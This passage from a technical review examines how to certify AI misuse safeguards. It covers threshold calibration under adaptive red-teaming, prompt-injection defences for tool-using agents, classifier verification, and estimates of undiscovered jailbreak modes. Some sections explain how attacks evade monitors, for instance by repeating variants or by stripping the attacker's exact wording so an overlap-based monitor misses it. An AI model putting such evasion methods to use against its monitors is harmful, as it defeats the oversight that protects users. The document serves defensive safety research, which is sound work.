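A campaign that adapts to the monitor violates both assumptions. As the search shifts toward attacks that get past the monitor, its later failures tend to score lower than its earlier ones. Calibrating on the whole campaign treats the crude early failures as typical of the next failure, although the most recent ones are a better guide.

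The problem continues after release, because attackers can keep trying until something works. Suppose the threshold lies just below the lowest score among 50 found failures, so that the average miss rate is at most 1 in 51. If each variant of an attack independently has a 1 in 51 chance of passing, an attacker who tries 35 variants has a 50% chance of getting one through, and 150 variants give a 95% chance. The miss rate per variant still matches the certified rate, but the attacker succeeds with whichever variant passes, not with one drawn at random. An attacker who learns from each blocked attempt would need fewer tries.

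### Tests on new datasets and attacks

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested certified thresholds on data that differed from the calibration data. Six open-weight models extracted names from text, answered questions or classified inputs, and a safeguard withheld answers with low confidence scores. None of these tasks concerned safety. In 16 transfers, Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another on which the model's error rate exceeded the target. In 14 of them, errors among the released answers still exceeded the target.

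Some of these failures follow from arithmetic. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and at most a share α of released answers may be wrong, the safeguard must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, even if it withholds only wrong ones. With 24% wrong answers and a target of 10%, that is 15.6%. A threshold calibrated on an easier dataset may withhold far less.

Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after each answer according to the errors so far. When the data changed gradually, this method cut the share of violations from 60% to 4%. But on the 16 transfers between datasets, it failed as often as the fixed threshold at all seven adjustment speeds.

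*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on agents that use tools. A tool call has several fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from a web page may legitimately end up in the body but should not change the recipient. The paper's safeguard sets a separate threshold for each kind of field, because an average over all fields can hide failures in a rare kind. In the paper's data, fields that name a recipient or other target made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit over all fields would therefore allow an attacker's value in up to about 8% of target fields (1% / 0.12).

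To test robustness, they froze the thresholds and applied them to eight new combinations of models and attacks, with a limit of 2% for target fields. They also recalibrated on part of the new data.

| Thresholds | Calibration | Tests within the limit | Average worst violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all fields | Frozen, conformal | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| One per kind of field | Frozen, ordinary | 100% | 0% |
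| One per kind of field | Frozen, conformal | 100% | 0% |
| One per kind of field | Repeated, ordinary | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| One per kind of field | Repeated, conformal | 97.5% | 0.8% |

Among the frozen thresholds, separating the fields produced the improvement. Conformal calibration made no measurable difference until the researchers recalibrated on new data, the only case in which it offers a guarantee. The frozen thresholds did better than the recalibrated ones, probably because they were stricter than the new data required. They blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. When the safeguard rejected flagged calls, the agents completed 9.9% of tasks, compared with 35.1% without a defence. Rahman and colleagues estimated these results by replaying recorded runs, so the agents could not try another way to finish a task.

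Some attacks defeated a frozen threshold. The monitor scores a field mainly by how much of its text also appears in untrusted material. When the researchers removed the attacker's exact wording from that material, an average of 4.8% of all target fields carried an attacker's value past a comparison method's frozen threshold, and 60% did in the worst case. Recalibrating the method with a separate threshold for each kind of field reduced the share to 0.04%, but the scores had become nearly uninformative, so the method blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

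The method can also certify less about rare kinds of field. Each split had only 0 to 22 calibration fields containing passwords or other credentials, far below the 99 needed for a limit of 1%. Rahman and colleagues pooled them with target and command fields, so the certificate covers the pool but not credentials alone.

If a threshold keeps the expected loss on the old distribution P at or below α, the expected loss on a new distribution Q is at most α + TV(P, Q). The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. In one test with gradually increasing noise, the loss passed 2% when the distance was about 0.41. The bound allowed a loss of 43% at that distance, so it has little practical use after a large change. A developer also rarely knows the distance between past and future attacks.

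### Correcting for a search that learns from the data

A more ambitious approach models how the search depends on earlier results. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) does this for protein design. A biologist measures some proteins, trains a model to predict a property such as brightness, and uses the model to propose a new protein that should be brighter. The measurements influence which protein comes next, but the relation between a protein and its brightness stays the same. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

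Their method gives each case a weight based on

v(x; D) = (probability of proposing x after seeing data D) / (probability of x in the original data).

The calculation is more demanding than ordinary importance weighting. It treats each old case as if it were the new one, works out what the search would have proposed after seeing all the others, and uses that version of D. The weighted guarantee holds for any prediction model and any sample size.

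For a safety threshold, the same guarantee would require four things.

- The original failures are independent draws from one known distribution.
- The developer can calculate how likely the next search is to try any given input, for every version of the earlier results that the method considers.
- The next search tries nothing that the first could not have produced.
- The relation between an input and the outcome stays the same, so the developer doesn't retrain the model or replace the judge in the meantime.

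The researchers could meet these conditions in the protein experiments because they drew the original proteins at random from 8,192 variants, all with known measurements, and chose the formula for proposing new ones. A red-teaming campaign would usually fail all four conditions, partly because its search probabilities are rarely known. Not knowing them also limits ordinary importance weighting.

Even with correct weights, the guarantee may be too weak to use. Suppose 50 old failures have a weight of 1 each, and the next search is ten times as likely as the first to try a certain input. If that input is the new case, it carries 10/60, or 17%, of the total weight. No threshold based on the old scores can then guarantee a miss rate below 17%, so the safeguard would have to flag everything to guarantee 5%. Fannjiang and colleagues describe the same effect in protein design, where the range of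 plausible predictions widens as designs move away from the original data.

If the developer trains the monitor on some failures and calibrates it on others that the search never used, the next search is independent of the calibration set once the monitor is fixed. The developer then needs only one ratio of probabilities for each input, but must still know its value.

Repeated rounds bring the dependence back. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory to shifts that accumulate over several rounds, which the one-step method does not describe. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies the remaining practical obstacle, which is that ratios of probabilities are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, and estimation errors void the guarantee. Long prompts and activations both have thousands of dimensions, so the obstacle applies to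 them.

### Guarantees that continue while the system changes

Calibration can also continue during use. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a hospital whose medical assistant receives weekly updates. They classify existing methods and conclude that those with a fixed calibration set, including conformal risk control, can't handle non-exchangeable data or updates to the monitor.

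Their own method places a running bet on each candidate threshold. The wealth starts at 1, rises a little whenever a released answer is good, and falls by more whenever one is bad. If the failure rate is α or higher throughout, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The operator can therefore check the wealth as often as desired without weakening the guarantee.

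With a limit of 5%, the largest possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95 after each good answer and reduces it to zero after a bad one. The wealth then reaches 1/0.05, or 20, after 59 good answers in a row, the same number as in the order-statistic bound. Khosravi and Huo cap the bet at half that size, so a bad answer only halves the wealth. They also require the wealth to reach a level higher than 20, because they test 15 thresholds at once.

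In simulated and live tests, their method was the only one of ten that always kept its guarantee without withholding everything. Kotte tried a related monitor on the same 16 transfers between datasets. The monitor certified none of them, but it released 65% to 97% of answers on data where the target was achievable.

This approach needs a reliable verdict on every released answer, which a misuse safeguard can rarely get. Khosravi and Huo's hospital setting has an automatic check for errors such as wrong doses, but no such check exists for most harmful requests, and the monitor itself can't supply the verdict. The full guarantee also assumes that loosening the threshold never makes failures less common, and that the system changes only a limited amount between resets.

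### Formal verification of guardrail classifiers

Statistical guarantees concern cases like those in a sample. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a classifier flags every point in a region. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply formal verification to three toxic-text classifiers they trained, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 10,000 toxic prompts to define the regions.

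Each classifier turns a prompt into a list of activations x₁, …, x_d, calculates z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with z. The researchers drew a box around the activations of the toxic prompts, with limits lᵢ and uᵢ in each dimension. The lowest value of z in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If the score at z_min is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. This test is exact and takes very little computation.

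Every box failed, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds the researchers tried. A box can fail because of a corner that is far from any real prompt. For example, if z = x₁ + x₂ and the toxic prompts lie at (0, 4) and (4, 0), both have z = 4, but the box around them includes (0, 0), where z = 0. The researchers rotated the boxes to fit the data more closely, which reduces this empty space but does not eliminate it.

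The classifier also missed some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes, scoring them between 0.002 and 0.070, well below either threshold. Any box containing a missed prompt must fail, so in those cases the proof adds nothing to what running the classifier on the same prompts would have shown.

A second approach fits a mixture of normal distributions to the toxic activations and calculates the share of the mixture above the threshold, which Kezins and colleagues call the certified coverage. They compare a threshold that balances recall against false positives with a "pessimistic" one, set at the lowest score among 100 toxic test prompts. The false positive rates in the table follow from the precision and recall they report on those 100 prompts and 100 harmless ones.

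| Classifier | Threshold | Certified coverage | Recall on test prompts | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT, pessimistic | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2, pessimistic | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama, both | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold, at least for BERT, where lowering the threshold raises coverage from 55% to 100%. As usual, the lower threshold also flags more harmless prompts, in this case more than half of them.

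Coverage is also a poor substitute for recall. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic test prompts at a threshold just below their lowest score. The order-statistic bound implies, with 95% confidence, that it would catch at least 97% of similar prompts, yet its certified coverage is 80%. If the test prompts resemble the 10,000 others, the fitted distribution describes the activations badly. A poor fit is plausible because the researchers had too few prompts to estimate how the activations of such a large model vary together. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts score above the threshold would estimate recall more directly.

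The proofs cover only the last step of each classifier, from activations to score, so they don't guarantee that a reworded toxic prompt will produce activations inside the region. There is also no region for any kind of harm missing from the 10,000 prompts.

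## Estimating the failures that the search missed

A safeguard flags any case that scores above its threshold, including failures of a kind that nobody has found yet. How many of those it catches depends on how they score, and the failures already found cannot settle that. In the invented example, a threshold of 2.33 would catch 75% of an undiscovered mode whose scores averaged 3, but only 1% of one that scored like harmless cases. If undiscovered modes make up a share u of failures in use, and recall on the known modes is R, overall recall lies between

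(1 − u) × R and (1 − u) × R + u.

If R is 50%, overall recall is between 45% and 55% when u is 10%, and between 30% and 70% when u is 40%. Any claim about overall recall therefore depends on u. The rarest failures that a search found give some indication of how much it missed, even though nobody can list the undiscovered modes.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a campaign has returned 200 failures, and six failure modes appear only once among them. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is

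f₁ / n = 6 / 200 = 3%,

where f₁ is the number of modes found exactly once (singletons) and n is the number of failures. The method is named after Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a textbook chapter, introduces it through the story of the Enigma cipher machine.

The estimate can be justified by treating each of the 200 failures as if it had come last. Exactly six of them would then have been the first of their mode, because none of the other 199 failures shares that mode. If the failures are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, the estimate is right on average.

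A single estimate can still be far from the true chance. Its standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, where f₂ is the number of modes found exactly twice. With four such modes, the standard error is √14 / 200, or 1.9 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 1% or 6%.

The 3% applies to the next failure from the same search, not the next failure in use. Suppose a fourth mode, D, makes up 10% of failures in use but only 0.1% of those the search returns. The chance that 200 found failures include none from mode D is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. If that happens and the counts for the other modes are 160, 36 and 4, there are no singletons, so the estimate is zero. This is close to the true chance that the search's next failure is from a new mode, which is 0.1%, but far from the 10% chance in use.

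The estimate also depends on how finely the developer groups the failures. It is 100% if every prompt counts as its own mode and zero if all the prompts count as one mode. ProbeAgent's groups of one would make the estimate 29%. Deleting the failures that HDBSCAN labels "noise" would make it zero, whatever the search found.

### Species discovery in software testing

Software testers have studied this problem for longer than people who test language models. Many use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another program and monitors it for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each input is like a captured animal, and its species is, for instance, the path the input takes through the code. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species already found indicate how much remains to be found.

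An undiscovered bug also counts as an undiscovered species, so the chance that the next input triggers a new bug can't exceed the chance that it belongs to a new species. This means a fuzzer that has found no bugs can still provide an upper limit on the risk. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, using the fuzzer AFL for a total of 8.2 months. Although AFL uses earlier results to choose new inputs, the estimates had a reasonably low bias that shrank as the campaigns went on.

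In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the risk when applied to greybox fuzzing, an error they call adaptive bias. A greybox fuzzer keeps each input that reaches new code and makes variations of it, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the campaign. An engineer who relies on these estimators might stop a campaign that should run orders of magnitude longer.

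For example, suppose a fuzzer has tried 10,000 inputs, and only the last one got past a password check. If that input reached the only singleton, the estimated chance that the next input reaches new code is 1 in 10,000. The fuzzer now makes variations of the successful input. If one in 20 of them reaches new code, the true chance is 5%, or 500 times the estimate.

Steering can also directly reduce the number of singletons. For example, a failure type stops being a singleton if it recurs in ProbeAgent's follow-up tasks. The estimate then falls even if just as many unknown failure types remain.

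### Corrections for feedback and dependence

Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved a new input. Mean Local makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them, giving more weight to inputs the fuzzer is more likely to pick next.

*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead shuffles the order of events within many stretches of a campaign. The shuffled stretches resemble random testing, so standard estimators apply to them, and the researchers use the trend across stretches to forecast how fast the fuzzer will reach new code. They ran 30 week-long campaigns on each of five programs. For four of the programs, their forecasts had at most a tenth of the error of an existing method from ecology.

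Another difficulty is that one input can make many discoveries at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a long branch that inputs rarely enter. When the 100th input enters it, the number of pieces of code reached exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 inputs gives 10.2, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one of these pieces. There are three, so their estimate is 3%.

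They compared the two methods on eight programs, running 20 random fuzzing campaigns of 24 hours on each. For the median program, the new estimator's error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. For the database program SQLite, the actual chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after an average of 6 minutes. A tester waiting for the estimate to reach that level would have stopped after 7 minutes with the new estimator and after almost six hours with Good–Turing.

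Both methods greatly overestimate the chance of finding a new bug, because most new code doesn't contain one. In four other tests, on programs with bugs that random fuzzing could find, the new estimate was still about 40 to 350 times the real chance.

Lee and Böhme also tested steered fuzzing on the eight programs. The typical errors in the table are geometric means.

| Estimator | Typical error |
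|---|---|
| Reset | 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting inputs instead of singletons | 33 times too high |

Reset would lead a tester to stop much too early. The other two estimators would waste time but not create false confidence. Böhme and colleagues had written that their estimators would let an engineer decide with confidence when to stop. These results support that claim only in that Mean Local usually errs toward stopping too late.

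### What carries over to language models

Lee and Böhme's way of counting also suits adversarial search. One conversation can reveal several failure modes, and one seed prompt can lead to dozens of related failures, so a developer can treat each seed, rather than each failure, as a draw. Suppose the 200 failures grew from 40 seeds, and eight of those seeds each produced at least one mode that no other seed did. The estimated chance that the next seed will reveal a new mode is 8/40, or 20%. The earlier 3% was the chance that the next failure would reveal one, so the two estimates are consistent, but 20% is more useful to someone deciding whether to try more seeds.

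The warning about feedback also applies to automated red-teaming, which steers toward earlier successes just as a fuzzer does. The corrections are harder to apply, because Mean Local requires the probability that the search will pick each saved input next, and few red-teaming campaigns can provide it.

Software testers also have a clearer definition of a species, because an instrumented program records exactly which code an input ran, while two people can disagree about whether two jailbreaks share a cause. The upper limit on bugs has an equivalent here only if the developer groups failures finely enough that every serious new failure counts as a new mode. Otherwise, a group called "role-play attacks" could contain both mild failures and a dangerous one that nobody has seen.

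The number of tests also differs. A fuzzer can run thousands of inputs per second, enough to estimate probabilities as low as one in a million. With 200 failures, the lowest estimate above zero is 0.5%.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting singletons requires failures that have already happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses queries that haven't yet produced a failure but might if repeated. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Even a query that a model almost always refuses may have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, and this probability varies between queries.

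Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests a simple pattern for large n:

log(−log Q(n)) falls in a straight line as log n rises.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the 1-in-100 query succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 query with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and it should shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries:

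- 1 in 10,000: 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%,
- 1 in 100,000: 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

Running each test query once would show no failures, but after 100,000 queries the developer should expect one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries. The forecast is sensitive to chance variation in the test's most successful query. If that query had succeeded with probability 10^(−3.5), the forecast would be 6.4% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

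The main tests covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on much larger sets. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten queries in a sample, with a baseline that fits a bell curve to the whole sample. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10.

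| What they forecast | Fit to the top ten | Fit to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so they erred on the side of caution more often.

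Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because a model can calculate that without generating many answers. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts of whether the best query would succeed in more than half of its tries were correct 75% of the time.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic or a small beta test, and say they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. Queries found by a steered search violate this assumption because the search selects those with high elicitation probabilities. The developer must also specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can forecast rarer ways of eliciting a known harm but not a harm nobody thought to measure.

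To choose a threshold τ, the developer could define the behaviour as a harmful answer that the monitor scores below τ, and forecast how often it will occur at each candidate τ. This should work best if the monitor reads the model's answers. If it reads only the query, flagged queries have an elicitation probability of exactly zero, and the straight line may not fit the unflagged ones.

### What a clean result is worth

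Many campaigns against a finished safeguard find nothing. Kaur measures what this shows by the likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Suppose "unsafe" means that 0.1% of prompts cause harm and "acceptable" means that 0.05% do. After 520 prompts without harm, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, the ratio is

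(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77.

Someone who thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test should now put the chance that it is unsafe at 44%. The same test is much more informative about more common harms.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
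| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such rare harms, not larger benchmarks.

At the 0.1% rate, one harmful answer among the 520 favours the unsafe system by 1.54 to one, which is stronger evidence than a clean result. At the 1% rate, one harmful answer favours the acceptable system by about seven to one, because an unsafe system would probably have produced about five.

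When the test is a search campaign instead of a fixed list of prompts, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the campaign succeeds against unsafe systems and against acceptable ones. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one campaign that finds no failures reduces the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold, but if they are 90% and 85%, five such campaigns in a row reduce the odds less than eightfold. A search can succeed against an acceptable system because "acceptable" allows some failures, or because its judge misclassifies harmless answers as harmful.

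Developers can estimate the success rate against unsafe systems with a positive control, a system they know is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The success rate against acceptable systems is harder to measure, because developers must first establish that a system is acceptable. An upper bound on that rate is enough for a cautious calculation.

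### Adaptive search and independent trials

The calculation for 520 prompts assumes that each prompt is an independent trial with the same chance of causing harm. In an adaptive search, each prompt depends on earlier results, and the chance of harm changes as the search proceeds.

Treating related prompts as independent trials can make a search that finds no failures look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is. Suppose an unsafe system is vulnerable to one of ten approaches, and a campaign picks one approach at random and spends all 520 prompts on it. The campaign has at least a 90% chance of finding nothing. A developer who treated the prompts as independent trials, each with a 1% chance of causing harm, would calculate that chance as only 0.5%.

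Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different operator or random seed and reuse nothing from the first run.

Separate campaigns may still miss the same failures, for instance because they use the same published jailbreaks or the same model to write attacks. Suppose one unsafe system in five has a weakness that none of the available tools can find, and each campaign has a 90% chance of finding the weakness in any of the others. Each campaign then finds the weakness in 72% of unsafe systems on average. If the campaigns were independent, the chance that five of them would all miss the weakness in an unsafe system would be 0.28⁵, or about 0.2%. The actual chance is about 20%, and running more campaigns of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

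Steering a search can also make it more informative than the same number of random prompts. Uesato and colleagues' search needed thousands of times fewer runs than random testing to find a humanoid's falls. Kaur's limit for rare harms depends on the number of trials growing in proportion to 1/p, where p is the harm rate, and Kaur accepts that an adaptive method that did better would move the limit. Cutting the number of trials by a fixed factor would not change how that number grows as harms become rarer. Kaur suspects that a model able to recognise tests would make the problem worse, but doesn't claim to have proved that the limit holds for adaptive search.

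### A stopping rule

Fuzzing researchers have proposed a rule for when to stop testing. The tester runs the fuzzer until the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice, then estimates the total number of species and continues until the fuzzer has found that many. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to test this rule, partly on artificial programs whose true totals are known. No results have been published yet. According to the paper, existing estimates of the total tend to be too low.

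Applying the rule to failure modes would be risky. If all modes were equally easy to find, the two counts would match when the search had found each mode twice on average, and about 14% of modes would still be missing. The counts also match when both are zero, as in the invented example with 160, 36 and 4 failures.

A team could instead use steered search to find failures and a separate random sample to decide when to stop.

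1. Before searching, write down a pool of seeds that combines many requests with many attack methods and includes samples of real traffic. Fix the number of tries per seed and the total budget.
2. Run a steered search, describe the modes it finds, and adjust the safeguard. When new modes become rare, freeze the safeguard and the descriptions.
3. Draw 152 unused seeds at random from the pool and try each one without feedback. Keep the attempts that the safeguard blocks, and have someone outside the team match all the failures to the descriptions.
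4. If any failure fits no description, return to step 2. Allow at most five rounds.
5. If every failure fits, run three steered campaigns from scratch, each with different people or tools. Check beforehand that each method can find a weakness the team has deliberately created, for instance by switching off one detector.
6. Stop if none of the three finds a new mode. Otherwise return to step 2, still within the limit of five rounds. If the rounds or the budget run out, report that as the reason for stopping, along with the latest results.

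The number 152 comes from the same calculation as the certificates for false positives. If at least 3% of the pool's seeds would reveal a new mode, the chance that 152 random ones reveal none is at most 0.97¹⁵², or about 1%. Over five rounds, the chance of wrongly passing step 4 is at most 5%. Lowering the 3% to 1% would take 459 seeds per round.

The number of campaigns, three, comes from Kaur's method for choosing how much evidence to require. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the evidence has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe at least a hundredfold. With success rates of 90% and 10%, two clean campaigns reduce those odds 81-fold and three reduce them 729-fold. Campaigns that are worse at distinguishing unsafe systems from safe ones would have to be repeated more times.

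The weakest part of the rule is the pool, because the 3% limit applies only to seeds drawn from it. As Kaur points out, a clean test places no limit on harm in use unless we assume some link between the test and use. If mode D requires an attack method that nobody put in the pool, the team can pass every random check without finding that mode.

The team can also pass too easily by describing the modes so broadly that every failure fits one. An outside reader helps only if the descriptions are narrow enough to exclude some failures. In step 5, a weakness that the team created is probably easier to find than one it doesn't know about, which makes the campaigns look more discriminating than they are. The blind-spot calculation also applies here, so three teams with the same tools may provide little more evidence than one.

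The rule also gives a harmless oddity the same weight as a catastrophic failure. For severe harms, the team could set a limit much lower than 3%, but the number of seeds would grow in proportion, and below some rate no practical sample would be large enough. The result holds only for the frozen system and the attacks available when the team stopped. If the team retrains the model or changes the threshold, or if someone publishes a new jailbreak, the team has reason to start again at step 1.
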